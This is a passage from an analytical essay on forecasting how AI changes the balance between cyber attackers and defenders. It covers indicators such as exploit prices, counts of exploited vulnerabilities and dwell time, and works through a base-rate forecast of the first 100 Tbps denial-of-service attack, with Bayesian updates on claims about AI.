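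This measure also improves in only one direction. Healey (2024) argued in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* that policymakers should say in advance how they expect a trend to change if their policy works. His example is the US military's policy of "defending forward", or disrupting attackers on their own networks. Its supporters never said whether attacks should drop sharply or just grow more slowly, so it is hard to tell whether the policy succeeded. Time to exploit would be just as hard to interpret if forecasters could count a fall as good news one year and bad news the next.

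### Nine indicators

The price of a working exploit should rise if software is getting harder to attack. Healey, Jain and Dab cite Crowdfense, which publishes prices for zero-days. Its price for a complete iPhone attack that needs no action from the owner rose from $3 million in 2019 to $5 million in 2024. The increase could reflect stronger defenses or more buyers.

AI should lower the cost of exploits if it makes them easy to build. In the Anthropic test that Healey cites, Claude Mythos Preview built eight exploits for well under $20,000 in total, or less than $2,500 each. That price can't be compared with the iPhone price because the model started from flaws that were already public. Healey, Jain and Dab therefore propose an index that tracks the price of a fixed basket of similar exploits, as a consumer price index does for groceries.

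The number of known exploited vulnerabilities varies by catalog. According to Jericho, CISA's catalog had 1,536 entries in March 2026, VulnCheck's had 4,621 and Flashpoint's had 6,810. Forecasters should therefore follow the growth of one catalog. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that VulnCheck found first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025, 15 percent more than in 2024.

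In the table, a leading indicator tends to change before the harm does, and a lagging one changes afterward.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who publishes it | If defense is gaining | How it can mislead | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom ratio | A defender's capacity divided by the record attack | Nobody, but Cloudflare publishes the capacity and most records | Rises | A large total can hide a full link at one site | Leads |
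| Attacks above 1 Tbps | Number of very large floods | Cloudflare | Falls | A few busy attackers can cause a spike | Moves with harm |
| Machines unpatched at first attack | Share of vulnerable machines without the fix | Nobody in full, Qualys in part | Falls | Customers of a security company may patch faster than others | Leads |
| Share of found flaws fixed | Fixes divided by flaws reported to maintainers | Anthropic | Rises | It also rises if Anthropic sends fewer reports | Leads |
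| Cost of a working exploit | Price of similar exploits over time | Crowdfense | Rises | More buyers also raise prices | Leads |
| Known exploited vulnerabilities | Flaws with first evidence of attacks that year | VulnCheck, CISA | Falls | More observers find more cases | Lags slightly |
| Open-weight lag | Months until open models match closed ones at hacking | AI Security Institute | Lengthens | It rests on a few models and tests | Leads |
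| Dwell time | Median time from break-in to detection | Mandiant | Falls | Ransomware gangs reveal themselves | Lags |
| Losses by firm size | Incidents and losses at small and large companies | Cyentia | Falls, including at small firms | New reporting rules add cases | Lags |

No single indicator is enough. Leading indicators give earlier warning, but the harm they point to may never come. According to an industry briefing quoted in AI Era, the fall in time to exploit had not brought a proportional rise in damage. Attackers still have other ways in, and exploits started only 32 percent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

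Forecasters can use the lagging indicators to check the leading ones. If the share of unpatched machines rises for two years but small companies' losses stay flat, that leading indicator deserves less weight. If losses rise too, something else may still be the cause, because charts like these show only correlation, as Healey warned in 2024.

For forecasts about AI, the share of discovered flaws that get fixed and the share of machines still unpatched when a flaw is first attacked deserve the most attention, because they cover the slow steps between finding a flaw and protecting people from it. The open-weight lag gives a rough deadline for those steps. The two DDoS indicators have better data, but they measure a contest between attackers and defenders that AI has not visibly changed.

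### A worked forecast: the first 100 Tbps attack

The record stands at 31.4 Tbps, from November 2025. If it grows at a constant annual rate g, the number of years until it reaches 100 Tbps is:

years = ln(100 ÷ 31.4) ÷ ln(1 + g)

At the long-run growth rate of 48 percent a year, the record would reach 100 Tbps in just under three years, in late 2028. At 30 percent, the rate from 2013 to 2024, it would take 4.4 years, until the spring of 2030. The least-squares line through all the record years up to 2025 also passes 100 Tbps in 2030, because its value for 2025 is only about 19 Tbps and the actual record was unusually high compared with that trend.

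A growth rate gives a date but no probability. To estimate the probability, a forecaster can count how often the record has grown enough in the past. It would have to grow 3.2-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. Assuming no new record before the end of 2026, it grew at least that much in five of the 15 overlapping two-year periods between the end of 2010 and the end of 2026. Dating attacks by when companies disclosed them, instead of when they happened, reduces the count to three, because Google was late to disclose the 2017 attack against it.

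The base rate is therefore between 20 and 33 percent. It rests on only two or three bursts of growth, so about 25 percent is a reasonable starting estimate for an attack of 100 Tbps by the end of 2028.

The question also has to be precise enough that two people who disagree beforehand will agree on the answer. One version is:

*Will an attack in 2027 or 2028 reach at least 100 Tbps, according to a measurement that the company receiving or filtering the traffic publishes by June 30, 2029?*

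Past records suggest several rules to settle in advance:

- Only measured traffic counts. Nokia's estimate that relay devices have a combined capacity above 250 Tbps would not qualify.
- The company's own peak counts, whatever interval it averages over, but the forecaster should record the interval if the company gives one.
- Test attacks count, since the 29.6 Tbps flood against a test server revealed as much about the botnet as a real attack would have.
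- Separate floods do not add up to one attack unless the company reports a single combined peak.
- A claim with contradictory figures, like Yewsafe's 18.4 Tbps, needs confirmation from another network.
- A disclosure as late as Google's does not change the answer, so a second question with a deadline in 2032 would be worth asking.

A "yes" would not mean that defense had failed. If Cloudflare's capacity kept growing by 40 percent a year from 500 Tbps in April 2026, it would reach about 1,200 Tbps by late 2028, or 12 times the size of the attack. With no growth, it would still be 5 times the size. Forecasters should therefore also ask what this headroom ratio will be on the same date and whether the attack took any protected service offline.

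### How much should the answer change one's view of AI?

The answer should change a forecaster's view only as far as the event is more likely under one view than under the other. If p is the probability of a claim beforehand, a the chance of a "yes" if the claim is true, and b the chance if it is false, then after a "yes" the probability becomes:

new probability = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The numbers below are illustrative guesses, starting from a probability of 50 percent for each claim.

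| Question | Claim about AI | Chance of "yes" if the claim is true | If it is false | Probability after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Tbps attack by the end of 2028? | AI is making botnets much larger | 45% | 25% | 64% | 42% |
| 100 Tbps attack by the end of 2028? | AI favors attackers who break in through software flaws | 30% | 25% | 55% | 48% |
| More machines unpatched at first attack in 2028 than in 2026? | AI favors attackers who break in through software flaws | 60% | 25% | 71% | 35% |

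A record denial-of-service flood should barely change anyone's view of how AI affects break-ins, because faster home connections or another kind of unprotected household device could produce one without AI. How the botnet captured its devices could matter more. The flood would be real evidence that AI had given attackers something new if investigators found that most of the devices were captured through flaws an AI system discovered, but almost no evidence about AI if the devices had factory-set passwords, like those Mirai used in 2016.
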